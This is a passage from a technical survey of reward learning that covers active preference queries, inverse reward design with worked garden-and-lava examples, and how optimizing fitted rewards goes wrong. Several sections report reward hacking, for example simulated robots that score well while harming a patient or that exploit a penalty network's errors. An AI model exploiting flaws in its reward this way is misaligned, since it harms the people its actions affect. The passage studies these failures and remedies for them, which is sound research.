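| Save 30 minutes, pay $12 more | 90% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Save 3 minutes and $1 | 87% | 0.23 | 0.005 |

Volume removal ranks the first three offers equally, although the third is about 36 times as informative as the second. Both have the same price per minute, but the third involves more money and time, which makes the driver's preference easier to see. Volume removal also ranks the last offer above the fourth, even though the driver's answer to the last would reveal almost nothing about the trade-off.

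Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions each. Simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers, depending on the task, with questions chosen by information gain, and 5.1 to 6.0 with questions chosen by volume removal. Adding an "about equal" answer reduced the errors under information gain to between 1.1 and 1.7. In a study with real people, each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three environments. They also compared the resulting behavior in two of the environments, and preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions in both. The participants had first ranked the features by importance, which may have made them more consistent than ordinary users.

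Both rules pick one question at a time, because planning the best sequence is intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible questions is finite, using information gain to choose three times as many questions one by one gathers at least 95% of the information in the best sequence. Their stopping rule assigns each question a penalty, such as for the person's time, and ends the questioning when no remaining question has an information gain above its penalty. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose questions in batches so that the person spends less time waiting for the computer to find the next one.

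### D-optimal designs

Choice surveys often fix all their questions before the first respondent answers. A D-optimal design is the set of questions that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix I(w). The volume of the confidence region around the fitted weights is proportional to 1/√(det I(w)), so this design minimizes that volume.

Suppose a survey can offer drivers savings of up to 20 minutes at prices of up to $10, and the designer expects weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per dollar. The D-optimal design asks two questions equally often, whether a driver would pay $1.14 to save 20 minutes and whether a driver would pay $8.86 for the same saving. Drivers with the expected weights accept the first offer 82% of the time and the second 18%. Neither question is a tie, because a tie would give the most precise information about the trade-off ratio but none about the size of the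 weights, and the determinant depends on both.

With 40 answers, the expected Fieller interval for the value of a minute runs from 13 to 37 cents. The four-question survey in the section on small samples needed 120 answers for an interval of 15 to 36 cents. Part of the improvement comes from using higher prices, since the four-question survey offered nothing above $4.

The design requires a guess at the weights that the survey is supposed to estimate. If these drivers' time weight is actually −0.2, so that they value a minute at 50 cents, they accept the $1.14 offer 97% of the time, and half of the questions provide little information. Assuming weights of zero is no safer, because the information matrix is then proportional to S, and the best design uses the largest uncorrelated differences available. Half of the questions would offer a route that is 20 minutes faster and $10 cheaper, which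 nearly everyone accepts. Designers can reduce this problem by running a small pilot survey and using the weights estimated from it to design the main one.

### Cutting planes

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure that cuts the feasible set near its center with every question. The procedure starts from a cube that contains all the permitted weights. For each question, it computes a center of the remaining region and chooses a boundary through that center. It then constructs two options whose difference vector is perpendicular to the boundary and scaled so that a person can judge it. The person's answer removes the weights on one side of the boundary.

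They consider two definitions of the center. The analytic center is the point that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its distances to all the boundaries, which keeps it away from every edge. For the driver with a between 1/4 and 2/3, it is the midpoint. The volumetric center takes more work to define but removes more volume per question, so Shi and Knox recommend it when answers are very expensive. With either center, the number of questions is on the order of

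d · log(dR/ε)

where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the permitted error. For ten features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 100 with logarithms to base 2, multiplied by a constant that depends on the method.

The guarantee assumes that the person always answers according to one fixed weight vector. Each new boundary passes through the region left by the earlier answers, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that no later answer can expose a mistake. One wrong answer permanently removes the true weights, and the procedure still ends with a small region that appears precise. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with noisy answers.

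### Imagined options

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also invent the options, and they tested the approach in simulations. Language models first discuss a task and write a short list of features, with a guessed range for each feature's total. Each invented option is a list of totals, drawn independently at random from these ranges. For example, one option might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases with milder rules. Independent draws remove the correlations that would exist among real outcomes.

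The two options in a pair differ in at most two features, to make the question easier. Without noise, a pair that differs in only one feature can reveal the sign of that feature's weight but not a trade-off. For noiseless answers, the selection rule uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest values of w·x over the feasible set. If both values have the same sign, all the remaining weight vectors give the same answer, and the pair scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the two values. The pair with the highest score is asked next.

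This score favors large differences, even when the cut is far from the middle. For the driver, saving 13 minutes for $11 gives values from −5 to 5, a score of 10. Saving 30 minutes for $12 gives values from −1.5 to 16, a higher score of 17.5, although a noiseless driver would have a 91% chance of accepting if every a between 1/4 and 2/3 were equally plausible. For noisy answers, the method trains ten small models and picks the pair on which their predicted probabilities vary most. With weights drawn from the driver's interval, this rule ranks the five offers in the table above in the same order as information gain does.

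Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried two target rewards in each of three simulated domains: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetes patient, and controlling automated cars on a highway. They collected either 1,000 noiseless or 2,000 noisy answers from simulated respondents. They then ranked 500 simulated outcomes twice, once by the fitted reward and once by the target reward, and scored the agreement between the two rankings from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical.

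With noisy answers, the scores were 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic targets and 0.74 and 0.71 for the insulin targets. For the highway target that rewards only average speed, the score was 0.90. Rewards that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the goals, without any comparisons, scored much lower on the first insulin target (0.27) but slightly higher on the second (0.79) and on highway speed (0.94). Replacing the LM-written features with the simulator's raw measurements lowered the insulin scores to 0.44 and 0.07.

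Results were less consistent when a language model answered the questions from a written description. With the realistic description, scores on the insulin targets were 0.85 and 0.89, but the score on the highway target that balances speed against safe distances was close to zero, compared with 0.27 for direct prompting. A very detailed description raised the highway score only to 0.20. On the pandemic target that penalizes tightening restrictions when infections are low, the score was 0.32 with the detailed description, compared with 0.73 with simulated answers.

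Two features of the experiments make the selection rule hard to judge. To simulate answers about imagined options, the researchers fitted a reward to the target's ranking of the same 500 outcomes they later used for scoring, which probably made the scores with simulated answers optimistic. Their method also needed no more answers than methods that compare real trajectories, and often fewer, but those methods used neural networks and randomly chosen pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the questions.

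### Near-ties, impossible options and the assumed model

Cutting the feasible set near its middle soon leads to questions the person finds nearly impossible to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 meters per second. Volume removal may select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second.

In the example of the driver's five halvings, suppose the true a is 0.5, so that a minute is worth $1, and scale each question so that the minutes and dollars at stake add up to 24. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the driver answers the first question wrongly 27% of the time, the third 44% and the fifth 48%. All five answers are right only 10% of the time, and otherwise the final interval misses the true value. Most misses are small, because the most likely mistakes are on near-ties. But if only the first answer is wrong, the final interval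 puts the value of a minute between 80 and 85 cents. A Bayesian method would give a much wider range from the same answers.

Near-ties are still useful when the analyst doesn't know how reward differences turn into choice probabilities. In the 40 comparisons of the previous section, logistic, probit and least-squares fits gave ratios between 4.5 and 7.3 because no pair traded one feature against the other. If the designer instead varies the price until people split evenly, that price gives the same trade-off ratio under all three models, since each gives a probability of one half when the reward difference is zero. But estimating where people split evenly takes many answers.

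A second objection is that the best question may involve an option that can't exist. Ge and colleagues assume that the designer can construct a pair with any difference vector. This is easy when the options consist of prices and times, but hard when they are written replies. Sadigh and colleagues construct only movements that the vehicle can perform. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason meaningfully about outcomes that could never happen. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving the options closer to familiar ones.

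Some options are also unsuitable for comparison. Bıyık describes users who compare the gaits of a powered exoskeleton while wearing it, where a bad gait can be uncomfortable or feel unsafe. These users also rate each gait in ordered categories such as "bad" or "good", so that the method can learn which region of gaits to avoid. Avoiding that region protects the user but excludes some informative questions.

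Choosing questions adaptively also increases dependence on the assumed model. The likelihood remains valid if the model is right, because each question depends only on earlier answers. But if the model is wrong, the selection rule may never pick the questions that would reveal the problem. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of how people choose.

This can happen with the earlier driver, who minds delay more on short trips than on long ones. If the model has a single time weight, the selection rule gives the same score to ten minutes saved on a short trip as to ten minutes saved on a long one. An arbitrary detail of the software, such as the order of the candidate pairs, may then determine which kind of trip the driver is asked about, and so whether the fitted weight approaches the driver's value of a minute on short trips or on long ones.

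## Inverse reward design: treating stated weights as evidence

Many designers write the weights themselves, without ever asking anyone to compare options. They watch what the robot does and adjust the weights until its behavior looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of rewards for self-driving cars, reports that all eight research teams that described their process had designed rewards this way.

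Weights that pass this kind of test are known to produce good behavior only in the situations the designer tried. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the designer's weights as evidence about the intended weights, much as the earlier sections treat a choice. Its method infers a probability distribution over the intended weights from the designer's weights and a model of the test situations.

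### A model of the designer

Let w̃ be the proxy weights that the designer wrote and w the intended ones. The training environment is the setting in which the designer tested w̃. A robot that plans with w̃ there collects certain feature totals on average, φ̃, so the true value of its behavior is w·φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w)

Designers are therefore more likely to write weights that lead to truly better behavior in training. The number β measures how reliably they do so. At β = 0 they pick weights at random, and as β grows they almost always pick weights that produce the best behavior. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ′ is the feature totals that the proxy would produce. Bayes' rule then gives

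P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w)

The weights w̃ affect the inference only through the behavior they produce in training, so two proxies that make the robot behave identically there count as the same evidence.

### A terrain missing from training

Suppose a robot crosses a garden to reach a target. It receives a reward of −1 for every square it enters, and the additional weights on grass and lava are unknown. The training garden has no lava. It offers a short route of six squares, three of them grass, and a long route of eight squares with no grass. The designer sets the grass weight to −1, leaves the lava weight at 0, sees the robot take the long route, and makes no further changes.

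Suppose also that the intended grass weight is 0, −0.5, −1 or −1.5 and the intended lava weight is −10, 0 or 10. All 12 combinations are equally plausible beforehand, and the designer could have written any of them. Six would have sent the robot along the long route and six along the short one, so the probability of the designer's proxy is

(1/6) · 1/(1 + exp(−β(R_long − R_short)))

where R_long and R_short are the true rewards of the two routes. Apart from the constant 1/6, this is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the long route over the short one. Here the designer's weights carry as much information as one comparison.

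| Grass weight | True advantage of the long route | Posterior, β = 0.1 | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 22% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 24% | 18% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 1 | 26% | 34% | 50% |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 28% | 43% | 50% |

The three lava weights each keep their prior probability of one third for any β, because neither route crosses lava. This is the span condition again, applied to differences between behaviors. The posterior is widest for lava, the terrain the designer didn't consider, but it would be just as wide if the designer had carefully considered lava and written −10, since the robot would have behaved the same way in training.

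### The normalizing constant

All the information about grass in this example comes from Z(w). The long route has a true reward of −8 under every candidate, so the numerator is the same for all of them. Z(w) is smaller when grass is heavily penalized, because proxies that lead to the short route would then have been poor choices. Without Z(w), the designer's proxy would also leave the grass weight at its prior.

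Computing Z(w) exactly requires planning with every proxy the designer could have written. With ten features and ten possible values for each weight, that is ten billion planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In one, they plan with a random sample of proxies and sum over those. Adding the candidate w to the sample helped.

The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

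Z(w) ≈ ( Σ exp(w·φ(trajectory)) )^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, by treating the proxy's behavior in training as β expert demonstrations. In the garden with β = 10, this substitution raises the posterior probability of a grass weight of −1.5 from 50% to 91%. Ten demonstrations of the long route suggest a strong preference for it, whereas a designer with β = 10 would reliably choose the long route even if it were only slightly better.

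### Planning for the worst plausible weights

Now suppose the robot works in a garden with lava. The direct route has six squares, one of them lava, and a detour has nine, none of them lava. Neither route has grass. The proxy gives the direct route −6 and the detour −9, so a robot that treats the proxy as the true reward drives through the lava.

Maximizing the expected reward over the posterior doesn't help. With a linear reward, this is the same as planning with the posterior mean, and the mean lava weight is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest reward under any of them is highest. The direct route could be worth as little as −16, so the robot takes the detour. (Planners can apply the same rule to weights learned from comparisons, where it is known as pessimism.)

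Worst-case planning depends on which behavior is assigned a reward of zero, a convention that has no effect on ordinary planning. If the direct route is the zero point under every weight vector, the detour is worth 7, −3 or −13, depending on the lava weight. The detour's worst case is now −13, so the planner drives through the lava, even though the robot's knowledge hasn't changed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features of the training behavior, and a measure of the total reward available across all trajectories. The training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also found that taking the minimum separately at each time step was more robust than taking it over the whole trajectory. With the per-step minimum, a single sampled weight vector has to capture the worst case for only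 one terrain rather than for every terrain at once.

### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In two simple conditions, the robot had features that directly indicated terrain types. One condition posed the same problem as the garden example. In the other, two sensors identified every terrain correctly in training, so their features were perfectly collinear and the data couldn't determine how to divide the weight between them. In the test maps, one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. A literal robot could head for the lava if its proxy relied on the wrong sensor, while the risk-averse robot went to a target on which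 both sensors agreed. The method reliably avoided lava in both conditions.

In two harder conditions, there was no lava feature, and the robot observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, a linear regression on 1,000 examples turned these values into weights on the raw numbers, and the results essentially matched those of the simple conditions. In the other, the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted squares into the three known terrains, and every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

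No person designed a reward in any of these experiments. The proxies were either random or fixed in advance, so the experiments tested the inference and the planner but not the model of how designers behave.

### One environment at a time

A designer with several test environments usually looks for one set of weights that works in all of them, but a change that improves behavior in one environment often worsens it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write separate proxy weights for each environment. They treat these proxies as conditionally independent given the intended weights, so the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by one likelihood per environment.

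Suppose the designer also tunes the robot for the garden with lava and writes a proxy with a lava weight of −10 that makes the robot take the detour. With β = 1, the probability that the intended lava weight is −10 rises from 33% to 98%. The second proxy can have any grass weight, because the first garden already provides the evidence about grass.

Ratner and colleagues ran two user studies, one with 30 people on a grid world and one with 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person, a vase and a table. Participants set the weights with sliders. Designing separate weights for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one set for all environments, and its ease-of-use ratings were 84.6% higher. In new environments, regret (the true reward lost by not planning with the true weights) was 69.8% lower.

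Some of that gain could have come from the Bayesian inference instead of the separate designs. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied the inference to the single set of weights, and the separate designs still had lower regret in both studies.

The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. When environments contained two or all five, the two processes performed about equally. Environments in which few weight vectors produced the desired route took longer to tune, but they led to less regret because they narrowed down the true weights more. Participants saw the desired route in advance, so the studies measured how well people can reproduce a known behavior, whereas real designers also have to decide what behavior they want.

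### Choosing among proxies

A finished proxy shows which behavior the designer considers best in training, but not how the designer would rank the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys flights. Its owner would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she penalizes only price and layovers. Because the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, she never notices that overnight flights have no penalty, and the program later buys one.

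Their method has the designer choose the best proxy from a small set, which is selected by expected information gain, the criterion described in the previous section. In the example, one proxy leads to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Small sets also make the normalizing constant Z(w) easy to compute, since it sums only over the proxies in the set.

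Mindermann and colleagues simulated designers on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and navigating a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Active selection of the sets reduced regret further. A second type of question, in which the designer sets one weight while the others stay fixed, also worked well.

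The method still can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training. Mindermann and colleagues did not test it with people, who may find it hard to choose between proxies that fail in different ways. Mindermann's and Ratner's groups both planned with the posterior mean, so the gains they report come from better weight estimates, not from caution about uncertain weights.

### Stated weights and comparisons in one posterior

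*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes both pairwise comparisons and stated weights as approximately rational choices from different sets of options. A person making a comparison chooses between two options, while a designer stating weights chooses from every proxy reward they could have written.

If the designer makes no errors, their choice of proxy implies that w·φ̃ ≥ w·φ′ for the behavior φ′ of every alternative proxy. One proxy therefore gives many inequalities, all favoring the same behavior φ̃, whereas a pairwise choice gives only one. But a pairwise choice can compare any two options, including two bad ones or two that never occur in training.

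If the answers are independent given w, their likelihoods multiply:

P(w | all data) ∝ P(w) · exp(β₁ w·φ̃)/Z(w) · Πᵢ 1/(1 + exp(−β₂ w·sᵢ))

As before, sᵢ is the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's. Designers and raters can have different error rates, so each source has its own β. In the original garden example, suppose a person also says they prefer the nine-square detour to the direct route through lava. With β₂ = 1, this single comparison raises the probability of a lava weight of −10 from 33% to 95%.

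Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm with three features and 1,371 candidate weight vectors. A proxy with equal weights produced the right movement in two training environments. Many other candidates did too, but some moved the arm too close to a person in new environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison left only candidates that produced the right movement in all four environments.

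Multiplying likelihoods can fail when the sources conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. If both likelihoods are sharply peaked, every weight vector is very unlikely under at least one of them, and the product may be highest at weights that are unlikely under both. They instead simulate a mixture of the behaviors that the two sources' rewards produce, then infer rewards that would explain the mixture. They prove that planning with any reward inferred this way earns at least as much true reward as planning with the worse of the two originals. The proof assumes that the planner is slightly random in the same way as the inference.

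### What the posterior takes for granted

In these formulas, β and w appear only as a product, so β acts as the inverse of the noise scale from the section on choice noise, and it can't be inferred from the proxy. If the intended grass weight is −0.5, the designer was wrong to prefer the long route. In the table, this weight has a posterior probability of 18% if β is 1, but only 0.3% if β is 10.

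Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β is much more harmful than underestimating it. They recommend estimating β by asking people to give feedback according to a known reward. In simulations, estimating β from 20 such answers worked about as well as knowing its true value. They tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but the same calibration could work for designers who write proxies.

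The prior determines how the robot treats anything missing from training. In the garden, the worst-case planner avoids lava only if the prior allows a lava weight below −3, because the detour lowers the reward by 3. With a prior that runs from −1 to 1, the robot would go straight through the lava. Whoever sets the prior doesn't have to list the unforeseen terrains but still has to decide how bad one could be.

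The inference also needs the right features. Mindermann and colleagues simulated designers whose true reward depended on products of features. Inference that assumed a plain weighted sum produced confident estimates but still had high regret. Shi and Knox work out the feature list before fitting any weights, using a guided process that breaks a task into its basic objectives and finds measurable variables for each. If a designer notices a missing feature later, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) computes that feature's values for the behavior of all the earlier proxies and infers the larger weight vector from the full history.

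The learner must also guess which proxies the designer considered. In the garden with lava, the second proxy was slightly stronger evidence than the comparison (98% against 95%) only because two-thirds of the permitted proxies would have sent the robot through the lava. If the designer never considered those, the extra confidence is unjustified. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied such errors with simulated demonstrations. Some had no effect on average. The worst was to assume that the person had rejected an excellent option that was never available, which could lead the learner to infer the opposite of the person's preferences.

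The most demanding assumption may be that the designer tests well. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites evidence that practitioners struggle to design rewards even for Hungry-Thirsty, a small test environment. Language models now often write and revise rewards, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) finds that watching the resulting behavior can be a poor check. Two of its authors rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with benchmark scores on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-assistance tasks. One robot scored well at scratching an itch while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A designer who approved that robot because force is hard to see on video would give inverse reward design strong evidence for the wrong weights.

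He and Dragan use the posterior to choose the next environment in which the designer tests the weights. In a driving simulation, they selected environments that would reveal the most about the intended weights. Some looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current weights caused a crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts, weights designed this way led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than weights designed on random environments or on those with the most traffic and obstacles.

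Even with a sound posterior, worst-case planning can prevent useful actions. If the unfamiliar terrain in the garden were worth 10 instead of −10, the detour would earn the robot 13 less true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a pot of gold, which their robot would avoid as readily as lava, and suggest asking the designer instead. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a robot that keeps working until its next step would rule out something the person might want. In their simulated kitchen, a robot unsure whether to make cake or toast should make dough, which both require, and then wait for more information. With their method, the robot usually did this, but it sometimes did nothing.

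## What optimization does with errors in the weights

A planner given a single fitted weight vector returns the option that scores highest under it, however uncertain the weights are, so errors that hardly affect predictions can determine which option it picks. Inverse reward design instead gives the planner a distribution over weights.

### Accurate predictions, poor choices

In the earlier driver example, the true weights are 0.5 on time saved and 0.5 on distance saved. The differences in the two features have a correlation of 0.9, and after 100 answers the difference between the two fitted weights has a best-case standard error of 0.89. An error of one standard error in favor of time saved gives fitted weights of about (0.95, 0.05), and an error of two gives about (1.39, −0.39).

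Both fits have the right sum, so the whole error is in how they divide it. Let p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 measure how far the two features rise together, and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 how far they move apart. If δ is the first fitted weight minus the second, then

true reward difference = p/√2

fitted reward difference = (p + δq)/√2

In the training pairs, p has a variance of 1.9 and q a variance of 0.1, so the standard deviation of the error term δq is 0.23δ times that of p. If the features are normally distributed, the true and fitted rewards rank the options in a training pair differently with probability arctan(0.23δ)/π, which is 6.5% for the first fit (δ = 0.9) and 12% for the second (δ = 1.78).

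Most of the disagreements are near-ties, so picking the option with the higher fitted reward in each training pair still achieves 98% of the possible gain over random picking with the first fit, and 93% with the second. Held-out answers would hardly reveal the error either, because the driver's choices are noisy. Even the true weights predict only 67% of the choices, and the first fit's accuracy is less than half a percentage point lower.

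Now suppose that an optimizer may pick any feature vector of length one, so that p² + q² = 1. The best choice is p = 1 and q = 0, with a true reward of 0.71. The optimizer instead maximizes p + δq, which gives

p = 1/√(1 + δ²) and q = δ/√(1 + δ²)

The true reward is proportional to p, so the optimizer obtains 1/√(1 + δ²) of the achievable value, which is 74% for the first fit and 49% for the second. Under the second fit, it picks the features (0.96, −0.27), which describe a longer route that saves time. The fitted reward of that route is 1.44, but its true reward is 0.35.

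These datasets are not unusual. The optimizer obtains about 81% of the achievable value, averaged over the sampling error in 100 answers. The average would be 96% if the features were uncorrelated in the training pairs.

### How far the optimizer can move features apart

The loss depends on which options the optimizer can reach. Suppose it can move the features apart k times as far as it can move them together, so that p² + (q/k)² = 1. It then obtains a share

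1/√(1 + δ²k²)

of the achievable value. In the training pairs, k is the ratio of the two standard deviations, or 0.23.

| Reach of the optimizer | Share of value, weights (0.95, 0.05) | Share of value, weights (1.39, −0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the training pairs (k = 0.23) | 98% | 93% |
| Equal in every direction (k = 1) | 74% | 49% |
| Three times as far apart as together (k = 3) | 35% | 18% |

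The best achievable true reward is 0.71 in every row. Giving the optimizer more options therefore lowers the true reward of its choice while raising the fitted reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a much more general argument of this kind. They prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of almost any fixed reward over outcomes does worse than random behavior. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable outcomes. The amount of data matters because a fitted reward can't contain more information about the true one than the answers do. A hundred yes-or-no choices carry at most 100 bits, and Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe reward would require impractically many bits. Their proof assumes that optimizing an arbitrary reward is far worse than acting at random.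 This may hold for a very capable agent in an open-ended environment, but it doesn't describe a route planner well.

### Thin coverage and pessimism

With S the second-moment matrix of the compared pairs, the error that Zhu and colleagues bound is √((ŵ − w)ᵀS(ŵ − w)), which shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). What it implies for a particular option z, relative to a reference option v, follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

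|(ŵ − w)·(z − v)| ≤ √((ŵ − w)ᵀS(ŵ − w)) · √((z − v)ᵀS⁻¹(z − v))

The second factor on the right measures how poorly the data cover the direction from v to z. In the driver's example, it is 0.73 for a unit step in which the two features rise together and 3.2 for a unit step in which one rises as the other falls.

The problem with four actions mentioned near the start takes this to an extreme. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

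| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. Under Bradley-Terry, B wins the comparison with C 27% of the time. When it does, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, so A or B has the highest fitted reward, and choosing either loses at least 1 relative to D. More comparisons of A with B provide no information about the first weight, so the average loss settles near 0.27 as n grows, well above the guaranteed minimum of 0.1. The error measure above still goes to zero, because only one of the n comparisons involves the first feature.

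Pessimism, the worst-case planning used in inverse reward design, avoids this loss. An option's pessimistic value is here its lowest reward relative to v under any weight vector within the error bound. If S is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here the permitted chance of failure), the loss is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)) · √((z\* − v)ᵀS⁻¹(z\* − v))

where z\* is the best option, C is a constant, and γ becomes smaller as the permitted size of features and weights grows. Only the coverage of the best option appears in the bound, so the data can cover bad options as thinly as they like.

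The proof splits the loss into a sum of three differences: the true reward of z\* minus its pessimistic value, the pessimistic value of z\* minus that of the chosen option, and the pessimistic value of the chosen option minus its true reward. The second can't be positive because the planner chose the option with the highest pessimistic value. The third can't be positive because a pessimistic value never exceeds the true reward when the true weights lie within the error bound. The loss is therefore at most the first difference, which depends only on how well the data cover z\*. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

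The choice of v matters as much here as the zero point did in inverse reward design. With C as the reference and enough data, the pessimistic planner picks D, because the comparisons of A with B also measure how much D differs from C. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. In their example that vector is B, and the rule fails because the rewards of C and D relative to B depend on the single comparison. The planner therefore picks A and loses 1, whichever way that comparison turned out.

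In the driver's example, a simple version of pessimism scores each option by its fitted reward minus 1.96 standard errors of that reward. This raises the share of value obtained from 74% to 99% under the first fit and from 49% to 94% under the second. It works well here partly because the driver's true weights point in the direction that the data cover best. If the driver cared only about time and the fit were exactly right, at (1, 0), ordinary optimization would obtain the full value and the pessimistic planner only 80%.

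### Evidence from simulated robots

Tien and colleagues found that accurate reward models led to bad behavior on three main tasks, including the robot-arm reaching task mentioned earlier. The reward models were small neural networks, not weighted sums, but their inputs were lists of features, some relevant to the true reward and others distractors. A computer labeled the pairs without error, using the true reward.

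The table gives results for the largest dataset, which has 52,326 comparisons. In the last three columns, the first number is for the robot trained on the learned reward and the second is for the robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | Relevant features, distractors | Held-out accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 5, 8 | 96.6% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 | 10% / 83% |
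| Feeding a patient | 19, 21 | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 19, 23 | 92.8% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward ranked the worse robot above the better one, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in the optimizer.

More comparisons helped in only one of the three tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but success at scratching never exceeded about 1%. The larger counts somewhat overstate the amount of data, since the 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs of only 324 recordings. If the reward were a weighted sum of features, they would contain at most 323 independent difference vectors.

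Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict the resulting behavior. When the simulated labels followed Bradley-Terry, which made about 3% of them wrong, accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels, but the robots did far worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5%. A larger network came closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the situations in the training data (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1), but was further from it on the situations that the trained robots reached (0.71 against 0.60).

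A simulated running robot was an exception. Its true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward still gave the worse robot a higher score, but with 52,326 it ranked the two correctly.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first penalized the robots for visiting situations that a separate network scored as unlike the training data, but the robots learned to exploit that network's errors too. The second added new comparisons in 50 rounds, each with ten recordings of the robot's latest behavior.

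Later work has found the same failure in language models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model to pick the odd one out of five foods, with four always from the same category, such as fruit. The rule "pick whatever isn't a fruit" fits this data perfectly. On a new category, the model often did no better than guessing, but a version that also saw unlabeled examples from that category learned the intended rule. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), reply length and style act as distractors in chatbot training, and the paper tries to separate such factors from those that affect the true reward. Hwang and colleagues attach a reason to each comparison and report up to twice the performance on new robot tasks when they train on the resulting rewards.

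### Max-min optimization over weights

The penalty that failed for Tien and colleagues has since worked better in a different form. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy reward over the behavior of a reference policy. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all such rewards.

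Optimizing a fitted reward can lose much of the achievable value even when the fitted and true rewards are highly correlated. In the driver's example, the first fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward over the training pairs, and the optimizer lost 26% of the achievable value. The second fit had a correlation of 0.93, and the optimizer lost 51%.

If both rewards are scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one under the reference policy, the worst case has a closed form:

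r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

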